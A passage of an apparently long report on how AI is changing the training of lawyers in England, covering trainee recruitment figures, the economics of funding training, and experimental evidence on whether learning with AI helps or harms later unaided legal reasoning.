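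The longer record is somewhat reassuring. Legal Cheek's *Exclusive research reveals training contract numbers remain stable* found that 67 City firms offered 1,961 places in the 2019 recruitment cycle, 2,267 at the peak in 2024 and 2,093 in 2026, still above the 2019 figure. At the Bar, Legal Cheek's *Six in ten pupil barristers are women, new figures show* (2026) reports 602 pupils in December 2025, up from 589 and the most on record.

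The steepest falls are among people who support lawyers. Advertised vacancies for paralegals, who do routine legal work without being qualified lawyers, have dropped by more than 60% since 2023, according to The Global Recruiter's *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (2026). *K&L Gates to axe 10% of support staff* (Winter, 2026) lists similar cuts to business services staff at Clifford Chance, Baker McKenzie and BCLP. The number of paralegal jobs may not have fallen, since vacancies also drop when fewer people leave. But paralegal work can count towards the two years' experience needed to become a solicitor, and many people without a training contract enter the profession this way. If AI is closing routes into the profession, paralegal work may be the first affected.

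Recruitment at large firms abroad is also mixed. Legal Cheek reports that Latham & Watkins is expanding its American summer programme from 122 students to around 170 in 2027, while Neely (2026) notes in *Legal AI raises US$550m as firms cut graduate intakes* that the Australian firm MinterEllison cut its graduate intake partly because of AI. The figures so far are not evidence of a sharp fall in the number of lawyers, but they don't rule one out, because firms recruit up to two years ahead and the trainees starting in 2026 got their offers when AI was much weaker.

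### Vos's rival forecast

Sir Geoffrey Vos took the opposite view in his April 2026 speech to law teachers, saying that lawyers will be needed "as much, if not more" in the machine age. He expected machines to inform or direct routine judicial decisions within 15 or 20 years. But people take far longer to understand and accept a decision than a machine takes to reach it, and he thought they would want other people to guide them. He also expected life to keep getting more complicated.

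Vos is relying on g in the formula above. His one piece of evidence was a noticeable rise in County Court claims as people use AI to write them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because many of those claimants are using AI instead of a lawyer. Although the extra claims make work for judges, they make work for lawyers only where the defendant hires one or the claimant can't manage the case alone.

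But Vos also said that, in the short run, AI was already reducing recruitment, because clients now bring an answer from AI for a lawyer to confirm and don't want to pay what the full advice used to cost. He said firms still hiring want people who are good with technology or clients. Legal Cheek's figures suggest that the reduction at large firms is small so far.

Both of Vos's observations could be right, which would be the worst outcome for supervision. The experienced lawyers of 2045 will have trained in the late 2020s. If firms recruit fewer trainees because clients won't pay today, and demand for human guidance then grows as Vos expects, the profession will be short of experienced lawyers and will have no quick way to train more.

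Vos expected research to shrink as a part of the job while analysis and strategy remained. He wanted students to keep learning basic subjects such as contract, tort, crime and property so that they can explain what machines produce, and he was having second thoughts about whether lawyers need to learn coding. He admitted that it will be hard to teach analytical skills when AI does the groundwork, but added, "I am sure we will find ways around that problem." He didn't say what those ways were. Lord Sales has proposed one, but it costs money.

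### Why firms would rather hire than train

Junior lawyers have always paid for most of their own training by doing routine work that clients bought. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano writes that an American firm could bill a first-year lawyer's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, which covered the lawyer's salary and left some money for the time others spent teaching.

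Some clients are questioning what they pay for junior lawyers' routine work now that AI can do it more cheaply. At a London event in November 2026, covered in Legal Futures' *Law firms must share AI savings with clients, warn GCs* (2026), Fiona Day of Lloyds Banking Group questioned how clients could go on justifying £500 an hour for junior lawyers to do what AI could do for a fraction of the cost. Pia Sarma of News UK did not want to pay for somebody to sit in a meeting and spend hours typing up notes. The speakers accepted that cutting routine work would leave juniors with fewer ways to develop judgement, but none of them offered to keep paying what they had paid before.

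Firms could in principle pay for the training themselves, as an investment. But Garicano, drawing on the economist Gary Becker, points out that a trained lawyer can take the skill to a rival. This is a particular problem for supervision, because the ability to spot a missing authority in an AI's draft is useful to any firm that uses AI, unlike knowledge of one firm's filing system.

Four American firms now pay City trainees up to £75,000 a year, according to *US firms bump City trainee pay to £75k* (Peacock, 2026). The other figures in this example are invented.

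- Supervision, office space and other costs add £45,000, so each trainee costs £120,000 a year.
- Before AI, clients pay for 500 hours of the trainee's work a year at £250 an hour, or £125,000. The firm makes £5,000 a year.
- After AI, clients pay for only 200 of those hours, or £50,000. The firm loses £70,000 a year, and £140,000 over the two years of training.

Some trainees then leave. In autumn 2026 Baker McKenzie kept eight of its 12 qualifying trainees and Macfarlanes kept 24 of 29, according to LawCareers.Net's *Baker McKenzie, Clifford Chance and Macfarlanes among firms revealing autumn trainee retention*. Not all of the others chose to join rivals, since firms don't offer every trainee a job. But a firm that loses £140,000 on each of 12 trainees and keeps eight has spent £210,000 for every lawyer it keeps. A rival that trains nobody could pay one of those lawyers an extra £35,000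 a year for four years, a total of only £140,000. Each firm therefore does better by letting the others train lawyers, but if they all stop training, there will soon be nobody to hire.

In this example, clients have stopped buying 300 hours of the trainee's year, and the firm loses that income whether or not it bans AI in training. The trainee could spend those hours researching and drafting by hand without losing the firm any more fees. The extra expense is the time a senior lawyer spends reading the work. A firm that has already decided to employ the trainee might therefore find Lord Sales's proposal fairly cheap, because employing the trainee is the larger expense.

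### When training still pays

The example treats a qualified lawyer's value as fixed, but AI may raise it. *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) compares the two effects using the expertise leverage ratio, which is the output of a fully trained person divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to do better than AI. If the ratio is above Euler's number (about 2.72), a career is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI.

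It may seem odd that e should turn up here, but a stripped-down version of the argument produces it. Say that a trained lawyer's output is worth 1 a year. The trainee has no money and pays for lessons by working for nothing, and the firm teaches gradually, because a trainee who already knew everything would leave. With n years of training left, finishing is worth e^(−rn) of a full career that starts today, where r is the rate at which people discount the future. The trainee stays only while their present output is no higher than that. A course of T years therefore has to start the trainee at e^(−rT), and the firm's gain from the whole course, in today's money, is:

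gain = T × e^(−rT)

This is largest when T = 1/r, so the trainee starts at 1/e, or about 37%, of a trained lawyer's output. The firm teaches the trainee up to that level for free and teaches the rest in exchange for work.

If AI can only do the work of trainees below the 37% level, the firm loses nothing, because it was already giving that knowledge away. If AI can do more than that, the firm must bring trainees up to the higher level before their work is worth having, which leaves it less knowledge to sell them.

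Suppose that a trained solicitor using AI produces £400,000 of work a year. If a novice who just beats AI produces £100,000, the ratio is 4 and training is safe. If AI improves until that novice has to produce £200,000 to beat it, the ratio is 2. Training then lasts 69% as long, but the firm's gain falls by only 6%. At £320,000 the ratio is 1.25, training lasts 22% as long and the gain is roughly half what it was at first. The decline is therefore gradual when the ratio first drops below e (about 2.72). The danger comes later, as AI's output approaches the trained lawyer's, although it would come sooner if this version included salaries and supervisors' time.

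Luis Rayo calls this a race in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026). AI raises both the floor, the level a beginner must exceed to be worth employing, and the ceiling, the level an expert can reach with AI's help. If the ceiling in the example rose to £800,000 while the floor stood at £200,000, the ratio would be back at 4. A law firm could estimate its own ratio by comparing what its best people produce using AI with what AI produces alone. If Richard Susskind is right about the early 2030s, the ratio for most legal work is heading for 1, and a firm that starts training a cadre in 2027 has only a few years to recover its investment.

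Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, describes how AI can make training worse even if firms hire as many juniors as ever. In his model, novices learn practical knowledge by working next to an expert and end up as good as that expert. They can't borrow to buy a place beside the best one, because a bank can't repossess what they have learned, and their wages can't go below zero, so they can offer only their labour. When AI makes that labour less valuable, the best experts take on fewer novices. The others learn from weaker experts and later become weaker teachers themselves. Output rises immediately, but growth can then slow for a long time.

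The figures for training places show some signs of this. The total barely changed, but Linklaters and Freshfields together cut 55 places, while Birketts, TLT and the personal injury firm Express Solicitors added 41. However, the American firms in London, which pay the most and can choose among the strongest graduates, also expanded. And the comparison assumes that a trainee learns more at Linklaters than at Birketts, which may be false, because trainees at smaller firms often work with clients on real problems much sooner.

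Ide also describes how AI could have the opposite effect, if it saves experts enough supervision time for each to take on more work and more novices. He thinks the early evidence fits displacement better. In his model, growth depends on how many novices learn from the best experts, which is a difficulty for Lord Sales's proposal. Six trainees who get much of a senior partner's time may learn more than 60 who share it, but only six people will then be able to teach what they learned.

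### Who could pay

The most profitable firms could bear the cost themselves. They have some protection from poaching, because they have watched each trainee for two years and know better than any rival which ones are good. A high-street firm that depends on legal aid can't afford to do this, so training paid for by firms would produce supervisors for work such as company takeovers but very few for evictions.

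Firms could bind trainees to stay. Rayo suggests that apprentices might agree to work for lower pay for an extended period after their training. Firms could also use a repayment clause. The trainee in the example might owe £140,000 on qualifying, with the debt falling to zero over four years. A rival could still hire that lawyer by paying off the debt, and the firm that did the training would get its money back. But an English court may refuse to enforce a clause that unreasonably restrains a person's trade, and a trainee who leaves early would have to pay the debt if no new employer did. Trainees with wealthy parents can take that risk more easily.

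Clients could pay through higher bills, but each client would then be paying to train lawyers for all the others. Firms have the same problem. Sarma suggested secondments, in which young lawyers work at a client's offices for a time. Secondments would teach commercial judgement, such as how to tell whether a supplier cares more about next year's order than about winning. They would teach less about research and drafting unless someone at the client had time to criticise the drafts.

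A levy would make firms that train nobody contribute. It could be collected through practising fees, of which individual solicitors pay 40% and firms pay the rest according to turnover, as Legal Futures' *SRA seeks extra £25m from profession "to fix the foundations"* explains. The Legal Services Act 2007 already allows regulators to spend this money on education and training. At a loss of £70,000 a year each, two years' intake at the 109 firms would cost about £357 million a year. That is well above the total that the SRA and Law Society plan to collect from the profession, according to Legal Futures' *SRA and Law Society to collect £224m from solicitors*. A cadre of one trainee in ten would cost about £36 million, or roughly £200 for each practising solicitor if firms paid nothing extra. The SRA's share of the individual fee was already due to rise from £190 to £240. A levy could therefore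 support a cadre but not every trainee, and a small firm in Hull might reasonably object to subsidising trainees who earn £75,000.

Public money already helps to train lawyers through apprenticeships. New solicitor apprenticeships rose from 107 in 2017/18 to 1,350 in 2023/24, according to the Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Education and training* (2026). That support looks insecure. *Don't cut legal apprenticeships to tackle NEETs crisis, providers warn* (Rose, 2026) reports fears that the government will sacrifice such training to reduce youth unemployment. Garicano points to Singapore, which refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training in judgement. Taxpayers have little reason to subsidise the training of takeover lawyers, whose clients can afford to fund it. The case is much stronger for trainees who may become judges, because everyone who goes to court benefits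 from a competent judge and no firm can charge them for that benefit.

Rayo would prefer to improve education so that graduates start work already able to do more than AI does alone. This would move much of the cost to students and the taxpayers who support them. It would also avoid the poaching problem, because people who pay for their own skills keep the benefit when they change employers.

For solicitors, a levy that funds a limited number of places seems the most promising of these, because firms can't avoid it by hiring other firms' trainees. Somebody would still have to decide who gets the places.

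### Choosing the cadre

An exam would be the easiest way to choose the cadre, but probably a poor one. Legal Futures' *SQE1 pass-rate falls to lowest-ever level* reports that 47% of candidates with qualifying work experience passed the first stage of the SQE, against 44% of those with none. If months of legal work make so little difference to the result, the exam mostly measures something other than the judgement that work is supposed to develop. Candidates from fee-paying schools also did better than those from state schools. The highest pass rate, 64%, was among those who attended fee-paying schools on bursaries covering at least 90% of the fees, so family money can't be the whole explanation. But those schools choose bursary pupils partly for ability, so picking lawyers by exam at 22 would carry forward selections the schools made when the candidates were 11.

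The later a firm chooses its supervisors, the better its evidence about them, but the more training it pays for. If a firm with 60 trainees wants six supervisors, giving all 60 two years of AI-free training takes 1,440 trainee-months. Choosing six at the start takes only 144, but the firm has to guess who will be suitable. It could instead train everyone without AI for six months, keep 12 for the remaining 18 months and choose six of those at the end, which takes 576. The firm would then see each trainee's unaided work before deciding who continues. The other 48 would still have six months of practice at reading cases for themselves, which would help if they ever need to check AI's work.

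The Bar is already highly selective about whom it trains. Legal Futures' *Number of Bar training course students continues to rise* reports 2,445 enrolments in 2024–25, about four for every pupil barrister, though some of those students plan to practise abroad. This selectivity hasn't kept women out, as they make up 60.3% of pupils and 41.9% of the whole Bar, according to the Bar Standards Board (2026). But students, unlike a firm's trainees, have usually paid for the course before they know whether they will get a pupillage, so the cost puts people off before chambers can consider them.

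Solicitor apprenticeships avoid this by paying people from the start. The title of Legal Futures' *“Clear evidence” that solicitor apprenticeships aid social mobility* reflects the regulator's view of them. They would be a good source of lawyers for the cadre as long as firms don't treat apprentices as cheap replacements for paralegals. An apprentice who spends six years feeding documents into an AI system may develop very little judgement.

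If the profession shrinks, the way it shrinks will also affect who becomes a judge, because the judges of the 2040s will come from the people who enter practice now. Cutting recruitment is easier than dismissing partners, so the losses would fall on the youngest group, which at the Bar also has the most women. If most of the intensive training goes to a few lawyers in rich commercial firms, the Judicial Appointments Commission would have to persuade them to take a large pay cut, and would still have few candidates trained as intensively in crime or family law.

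In the same speech, Lord Sales raised the possibility that AI might decide some disputes at first instance, with a human court reviewing the results. He mentioned low-value civil claims as an area for experiment. Many part-time judges start on small cases like these, where a mistake does limited damage and an appeal can correct it. If AI took over these cases, the courts might need fewer judges, but new judges would start on harder cases with less experience of judging.

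## Which parts of training to do without AI

Lord Sales listed research, analysis, drafting and reasoning as the tasks the expert cadre should learn to do without AI. That list covers nearly everything a junior lawyer does at a desk and is probably too broad. In trials where people learned with AI and then worked without it, some did better than people who never had AI and some did worse. The difference seems to depend largely on whether the AI explained the material to them or did the work for them.

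### How routine work might build judgement

Lord Sales gave examples of work that juniors learn from, but said little about how the learning happens. In *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer?*, Cline, an American lawyer who specialises in AI governance, explains it through three mechanisms. Most of Lord Sales's examples fit one of them.

Drafting is the first part of training to do without AI. A junior who writes a note has to recall the law, organise it, notice what is missing and commit to a view before knowing whether it is right. Reviewing a finished draft lets them skip most of this. Cline thinks that writing forty motions to dismiss, which ask a court to throw out a claim at an early stage, teaches things that reading forty excellent ones never could. Lord Sales made a similar point with the example of a junior who watches a more experienced lawyer critique a note in detail.

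Lawyers who look for a case by hand also read the cases around it, and after a few years they know which authorities are related and where the courts disagree. An AI tool that returns the three most relevant cases answers the question without teaching them this. Reading Lord Sales's 50 cases slowly would teach it. This knowledge matters a great deal for supervision, because a lawyer who has it can suspect that an AI's note has left something out before knowing what is missing.

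Cline's third mechanism is calibration, which means learning how strong a point is. Lawyers learn this by being wrong, for example when they lose an application they expected to win. Lord Sales similarly remarks that juniors make bad points and find out why those points are bad. Cline worries that AI presents settled and unsettled law in the same confident, well-formatted prose, so juniors encounter less uncertainty.

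His other example, disclosure, doesn't fit any of Cline's three mechanisms, which are all about law, because it teaches juniors about facts. A supervisor who has only learned the facts of a case from an AI's chronology may never think to ask why there are no emails from March.

Cline reports no experiment of her own, and some of the research she cites points the other way. To support her point about research, she cites *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*, a 2006 paper by Kirschner, Sweller and Clark. They argued that beginners learn more from explanations and worked examples than from working things out for themselves, which sounds more like an argument for letting AI explain things. She also relies on Ericsson and colleagues' work on deliberate practice, in which learners need quick feedback and a chance to correct their mistakes. A trainee who drafts without AI gets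 neither of these if the partner is too busy to read the draft.

Her boldest claim is that a competent AI draft is worse for learning than no draft. A trial in Minnesota came close to testing this.

### The Minnesota trial

Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, professors at the University of Minnesota Law School, published *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* in April 2026. They predicted that students who used AI to summarise some law would later struggle to apply it on their own. They randomly assigned about 100 second- and third-year law students to do the first task with or without AI. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* gives the tasks and time limits.

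| Task | Time limit | What students could consult | AI-first group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a legal rule from five sources | 75 minutes | The sources | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No AI |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions | 10 minutes | Nothing | No AI | No AI |
| Apply the rule to a client's facts in a memo | 60 minutes | Their own summary | No AI | No AI |
| Revise that memo | 20 minutes | Their own memo | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

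The rule concerned servitudes on personal property, restrictions that stay attached to goods when the owner sells them. The researchers chose an unfamiliar subject so that students would have to learn it during the session. They told the AI-first group how to use Gemini, then one of Google's leading models. Schwarcz explains in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that students uploaded the sources and asked Gemini to synthesize them, then read the sources to check the synthesis and asked follow-up questions about anything unclear.

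According to *The evidence underneath* (2026), a review of research on AI and education, the AI-first group's summaries scored 60% higher than the comparison group's, a difference of 1.2 standard deviations. Both groups averaged about 3.9 out of six on the closed-book questions. The AI-first group scored 24% higher on the application memo, which nobody could use AI to write. The researchers had registered the opposite prediction in advance, so they can hardly have been looking for this result.

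Schwarcz argues that AI gave students a better understanding of the rule, which they kept when they no longer had the AI. He points out that the AI-first group's advantage disappears once the analysis controls for the quality of each student's summary. But students had those summaries in front of them while they wrote the application memo, and the two groups did equally well when they had to answer from memory. The AI-first group's advantage may therefore have come from better notes rather than better understanding.

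This may not matter for a practising lawyer, who nearly always has notes to hand. It matters for a trainee, who does the exercise partly to get better at the next problem, for which there are no notes yet. The test also had only six questions, so it could easily have missed a modest gain in understanding. The researchers could have distinguished between the two explanations by taking the summaries away from half of each group.

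In the last task, revising with Gemini improved the weaker memos and made the stronger ones worse. *The evidence underneath* reports a gain of 1.91 points for the lowest scorer and a loss of 8.08 for the highest. Schwarcz suspects that students were tired and short of time, and didn't notice Gemini making careful wording vaguer and more repetitive. The highest-scoring memo also probably owed some of its lead to luck, so it would tend to score lower at a second marking whatever the student did to it. Because nobody revised without AI, the trial can't show how much of the drop Gemini caused.

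Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that the professors advise lawyers to use AI only where they can assess its reasoning, to give it narrow parts of a project, and to limit its use when they are tired or close to a deadline.

### What the critics said

Some of the best objections, along with Schwarcz's replies, are in the comments on *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports.

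One reader thought that 75 minutes was too short to read the sources properly and write a memo, so the trial had really compared AI's help with a rushed reading. Schwarcz answered that the sources ran to only 12 pages, the memo was to be about 750 words, and the researchers had tested the time limit beforehand. He added that the comparison group had used 69 of the 75 minutes on average. With an average that close to the maximum, the limit probably constrained many students, so the figure supports the reader's objection at least as much as Schwarcz's reply.

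Schwarcz conceded that he couldn't tell how students had divided their time between reading and writing, and that some would have done better with more time. But he said that lawyers work to deadlines too. That is a good defence of the trial as a model of legal practice, but it works less well for training, because Lord Sales wants firms to give some juniors time for the slow reading that practice doesn't allow.

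Another limitation is that the researchers supplied the sources, split the assignment into steps and prescribed how to use the AI. Schwarcz accepts that this structure was artificial and may be one reason AI helped. A partner who asks for a memo provides none of these things, and a trainee using Gemini without guidance might well ask it for the whole memo.

A third reader distinguished applying an existing framework from building one for a messy situation, such as advising a distressed client with several possible claims. The trial tested the first kind of reasoning, so its results bear on whether a supervisor can tell when an AI has misapplied a rule, but not when it has chosen the wrong point to argue.

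The trial's most serious limitation is that it took only three hours. Schwarcz says it can't show what years of using AI do to a lawyer's skills, which he considers the biggest risk. He still bans AI in his first-year classes. Everyone in the trial had finished at least one year of law school and already knew how to read a case, so the result is compatible with Lord Sales's proposal. AI may be a good way to learn a new area of law for people who have already learned to read law without it.

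### Explaining and producing

Bastani and colleagues (2025) set the pattern for this research with an experiment in a Turkish high school. Pupils who had practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4 scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI than pupils who had practised without it. A version that gave teacher-written hints instead of solutions removed most of the harm. GPT-4 is now very old, but a newer model would do pupils' work for them at least as readily.

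University students did better in an experiment by Contractor and Reyes (*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, 2026). The researchers gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half could use ChatGPT. Everyone then took a test without AI. When they came back a week later, they took a second test and wrote another essay, both without advance notice.

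Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the immediate test. A few broke the rules by looking up answers, which may explain about a fifth of the gap. A week later, when nobody broke the rules, they were still 3.9 points ahead, or 0.21 standard deviations. Graders also rated their unaided essays 0.24 standard deviations higher. Both later results fall just short of statistical significance.

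Contractor and Reyes then read the chat logs. Forty-six students had used AI to explain things or comment on their work, seven had it do the work, and 20 did both. The seven handed in first essays that scored 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. A week later, writing alone, the seven scored slightly below those students. The students who had asked for explanations or comments kept their lead on the test.

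Seven people are too few to settle anything, and they chose how to use the AI, so they may already have been less interested in learning. Better evidence comes from six other experiments that Contractor and Reyes review. In these, researchers randomly chose some learners to steer away from simply taking answers, for example by requiring notes or having the AI hold answers back. This raised later unaided scores in four of the six experiments, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the other two, learners given written guidance pasted questions into the AI less, but their exam scores stayed the same.

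Professionals can also learn less when AI produces the work. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment for Anthropic in which programmers worked on tasks using a code library they didn't know. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for those without. Among those with AI, the programmers who asked it to explain its code did better than those who had it do the task or kept asking it to fix their errors.

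This result conflicts with the Minnesota trial less than it seems to. In both studies, people used AI on something unfamiliar and then had to manage without it, but the programmers' goal was working code, which they could produce without understanding the library. The law students had instructions to read the sources, and knew the subject only through that reading and the AI's synthesis. And on the fairest comparison, a test without notes, the law students who had used AI did no better than the others.

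### When AI saves time

Contractor and Reyes gave everybody the same amount of time, while firms use AI partly to spend less. Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much time a learner can save before the benefit disappears. Students without AI got 31% of the questions right before the session and 50% a week later, a gain of about 19 points. AI added 3.9 points, for a gain of about 23. If people learn in proportion to the time they spend, then:

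time needed with AI = 19.4 ÷ 23.3 = 83% of the time needed without it

On this estimate, a student who uses AI to finish more than 17% faster learns less from the task than a student without AI. The estimate is crude, because the two tests had different questions and the first minutes on a subject probably teach more than the last. But earlier trials of AI on legal tasks implied time savings of 33% to 57%, well above 17%. A trainee who finished that much faster would learn less from each task and would have to do more tasks to catch up.

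Strömberg and colleagues, whose work Contractor and Reyes also review, found something similar among Chinese secondary school pupils. Among pupils who used AI, exam losses were concentrated in those who finished their homework fastest. Those who spent as long on it as pupils without AI did just as well in the exam. A firm that wants trainees to learn while using AI should therefore check how long they spend on each task. If a research memo used to take two days and now takes a morning, the trainee has probably skipped most of the reading.

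### Longer trials and harder tests

Lord Sales is worried about what happens over ten years, but the longest trials cover a few months. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that classes whose teachers had built AI into the course did 0.32 standard deviations better on exams that students mostly sat with pen and paper under supervision. The true effect could plausibly be between 0.06 and 0.59. The gain may not carry over to trainees who decide for themselves how to use a chatbot.

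The evidence closest to Lord Sales's concern is a 2026 study of patent lawyers by Autor and colleagues. Contractor and Reyes report that, in this study, an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. The study appears to be the trial registered in Autor (2025), *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*. In that trial, lawyers draft parts of a patent for a new invention and criticise two existing drafts, then repeat both tasks three months later. Between the two sessions, the treatment group has access to the AI for everyday work.

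Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to see why the AI's version of a claim was better than theirs, and remembered it. This fits Cline's argument that people need expertise to learn from reviewing a draft. The juniors didn't improve, though the trial doesn't show that AI harmed them. It also gives firms no reason to expect juniors to pick up judgement by working alongside a good AI.

It also tested people on fresh problems, whereas most trials of learning with AI test the subject people have just studied. A supervisor has to check work on points that nobody taught them, so it matters whether practice on one problem helps them with the next.

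AI may help with some abilities more than others, even within one exam. *AI Cosmos* (2026), a paper from Tsinghua University, describes a trial in which students prepared for bar exam questions with one of three AI systems. Among the 111 students analysed, scores on multiple-choice questions about legal scenarios rose by 18 to 27 points out of 100, depending on the system. Scores on written answers, where students had to construct an argument themselves, rose by only six to eight points. Every student used AI, so the trial didn't measure what they would have gained from a textbook.

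### One memo, three orders of training

Firms could combine AI with trainees' own work in at least three ways. On a research memo, for example, trainees could work without AI first and use it afterwards. They could instead start with AI to get an overview of the topic and then work unaided. Or they could work with an AI tutor that asks questions and gives hints but doesn't give the answers.

Suppose a physiotherapy business has a ten-year lease on an office floor. It can end the lease after five years if it gives notice and returns the floor with "vacant possession". The business moves out on time but leaves behind partition walls it had put up. The landlord says the lease therefore continues, with £400,000 of rent still to pay. A partner at the business's law firm asks a trainee whether the lease has ended.

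Two cases matter most. In *Capitol Park v Global Radio* in 2021, the Court of Appeal held that a tenant that had stripped out ceilings and radiators had still given vacant possession, because the phrase concerns people, belongings and legal rights, not the state of the building. In *Riverside Park v NHS Property Services* in 2016, a High Court judge held that a tenant had not given vacant possession because the partitions it left behind counted as belongings. Someone who had read only the first case might tell the client that it was safe, without knowing to ask how the client had fixed the partitions to the building.

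#### Without AI first

The trainee spends two days with a textbook and a database, reads a dozen cases, finds *Capitol Park* and concludes that the client is free. The partner reads the draft and asks whether a partition is part of the building. The trainee goes back, finds *Riverside Park*, rings the client to ask about screws and rewrites the memo. The trainee asks an AI for its own memo only after finishing the rewrite, then compares the two.

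This order uses all three of Cline's mechanisms. The trainee has committed to a view, been wrong, and learned where one line of cases stops and another begins. Working in this order also prepares the trainee to read the AI's version critically. Schwarcz, Das and colleagues (2026) argue that lawyers often struggle to understand AI's answers on complex or unfamiliar issues, and that juniors struggle most. People may also not notice when AI doesn't help. According to *The evidence underneath*, participants in the earlier trial of six legal tasks rated AI about equally helpful on all of them, although it brought no benefit when they drafted a confidentiality agreement.

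The most direct evidence against this order comes from *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (2025), an experiment with 334 university students preparing for an exam. One group had only a textbook, another had to read alone before using an AI tutor, and a third could use the tutor throughout. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations overall. Students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to read first, according to the blog post *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*. They seem to have done better because they could ask for help as soon as they got stuck.

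A trainee who doesn't know what vacant possession means could likewise waste a morning. However, the experiment covered preparation for one exam, and the students who read first got no help while reading. The trainee has a partner, whose question about the partitions improves the memo more than two days of solitary reading and keeps the trainee from practising a mistake.

This order would most likely fail in a firm the same way. Partners would be too busy to mark the drafts, leaving trainees without AI or teaching. A firm could spot this early by counting how many drafts come back with comments. It would be a more serious failure if, after a year, these trainees handled a new problem no better than colleagues who had used AI from the start.

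#### AI for orientation, then unaided work

Here the trainee spends half an hour asking an AI to explain break clauses and vacant possession and to suggest where to start. Then the trainee closes the AI, reads the cases in full and writes the memo alone.

The Minnesota trial supports this order more than any other, and Contractor and Reyes's results are consistent with it. It also takes less time. The trainee might finish in a day and a half, with almost all of that time spent reading and writing. The partner gets a better first draft and can focus feedback on harder points.

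The trainee may adopt the AI's view of the problem. If the AI explains that the condition of the building is irrelevant, which is a fair summary of *Capitol Park*, the trainee may treat the partitions as a matter of condition and never ask how the client attached them. The memo would be wrong but clear and well organised, so the partner would find the mistake harder to notice than the clumsier ones of a trainee who had worked alone.

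To check whether a trainee is just filling in the AI's outline, the partner can ask to see the outline next to the memo. If, month after month, the memos contain no case or question that was missing from the outline, the trainee is just filling it in. The partner could also ask the trainee to explain the answer the next morning without notes, since the Minnesota students may have gained only better notes from AI.

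#### A tutor that withholds answers

In the third order, the trainee works with an AI tutor instructed never to give the answer. The trainee drafts a paragraph saying that the client is free of the lease. The tutor asks what the tenant in *Capitol Park* had done to the building, and whether the client did the same. The trainee realises that the tenant in that case took too much away, while the client left something behind, and starts looking for a case about things left behind.

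Bastani and colleagues' results with hints are early evidence for this approach, and most of the experiments that steered learners away from ready-made answers also support it. It could also reduce the demand on senior lawyers' time, which is the main burden of AI-free training. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI and human tutors for the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate study, and found equivalent gains. An AI tutor could read a trainee's repeated drafts late at night, which partners would not want to do.

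Telling a chatbot to behave like a teacher may not be enough. In the Tsinghua trial, students whose chatbot had such instructions gained 18.5 points and those with an ordinary chatbot gained 15.7, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Students using the researchers' own system, which puts them in a scene with several AI characters, gained 22.8 points. This was clearly more than with the ordinary chatbot, but not clearly more than with the one told to act like a teacher. A follow-up four weeks later was too small to show whether any advantage lasted. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a mathematics trial in which the AI tutor's value depended on the exercises used with it. The most encouraging results came when students had to keep practising until they had mastered a skill.

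Learners can also ignore a tutor. Cardoso-Silva (2026), in *Do AI course tutors scaffold learning or smooth away the struggle?*, gives the example of Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education charity Khan Academy designed to teach by asking questions. In 2024 the charity's founder, Sal Khan, called AI tutoring the biggest positive transformation education had ever seen. By April 2026 he was saying that for many students it had been a non-event. If trainees at a law firm were using an ordinary chatbot on their phones to write a memo instead of working through it with the tutor, the firm would see little use or two-word replies in the tutor's logs.

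A less obvious risk is that a trainee uses the tutor properly but comes to depend on it. The tutor raised the difference between taking things away and leaving them behind, so the trainee only had to answer a question that a supervisor would have to think of unprompted. If a trainee writes good memos with the tutor but misses obvious questions without it, the tutor has been doing the part that most needed practice. It should therefore give fewer hints as the months go by, and none on every third or fourth memo.

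### Which tasks to protect

This evidence gives more support to keeping AI out of the steps where a trainee would otherwise hand over the thinking. None of it supports removing AI from all of a trainee's research and analysis. For the lease memo, the trainee would read the two cases in full, decide whether the client is free of the lease, say how confident they are in that decision, and write the first draft, all without AI. AI could explain what a break clause is beforehand and criticise the draft afterwards, but it shouldn't rewrite the finished memo.

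The right order probably changes with experience. For the first six months or so, it seems better for trainees to work without AI, with a person available to answer basic questions. The law students who benefited from AI could already read cases, and the junior patent lawyers got no lasting benefit from it. Unnecessary caution would slow trainees down somewhat, but a firm that allows AI too early may have trainees who never learned to form a view of their own, and few ways of finding out. After those first months, orientation followed by unaided work looks better for each new area of law. A tutor can help at either stage if partners are short of time.

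This schedule is an uncertain judgement, because no trial has followed beginners long enough to compare different orders of training. There is even less evidence on disclosure, because none of these trials asked anyone to work out what had happened from a disorganised set of documents. Until someone runs a trial that does, a firm could have each trainee read one real client's files from beginning to end and write the chronology by hand before looking at the AI's.

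## How to keep AI out of study and exams

Training lawyers to read the cases, take a view and write the first draft without AI means keeping them away from a tool on their phones. Law schools have more experience of this than law firms, but their control is mostly limited to the exam. Invigilators can ensure that students write their answers without AI, though those students may have used it all term to prepare. Lord Sales's protected training would also have to cover work done during term, which is much harder to police.

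### Berkeley's default ban

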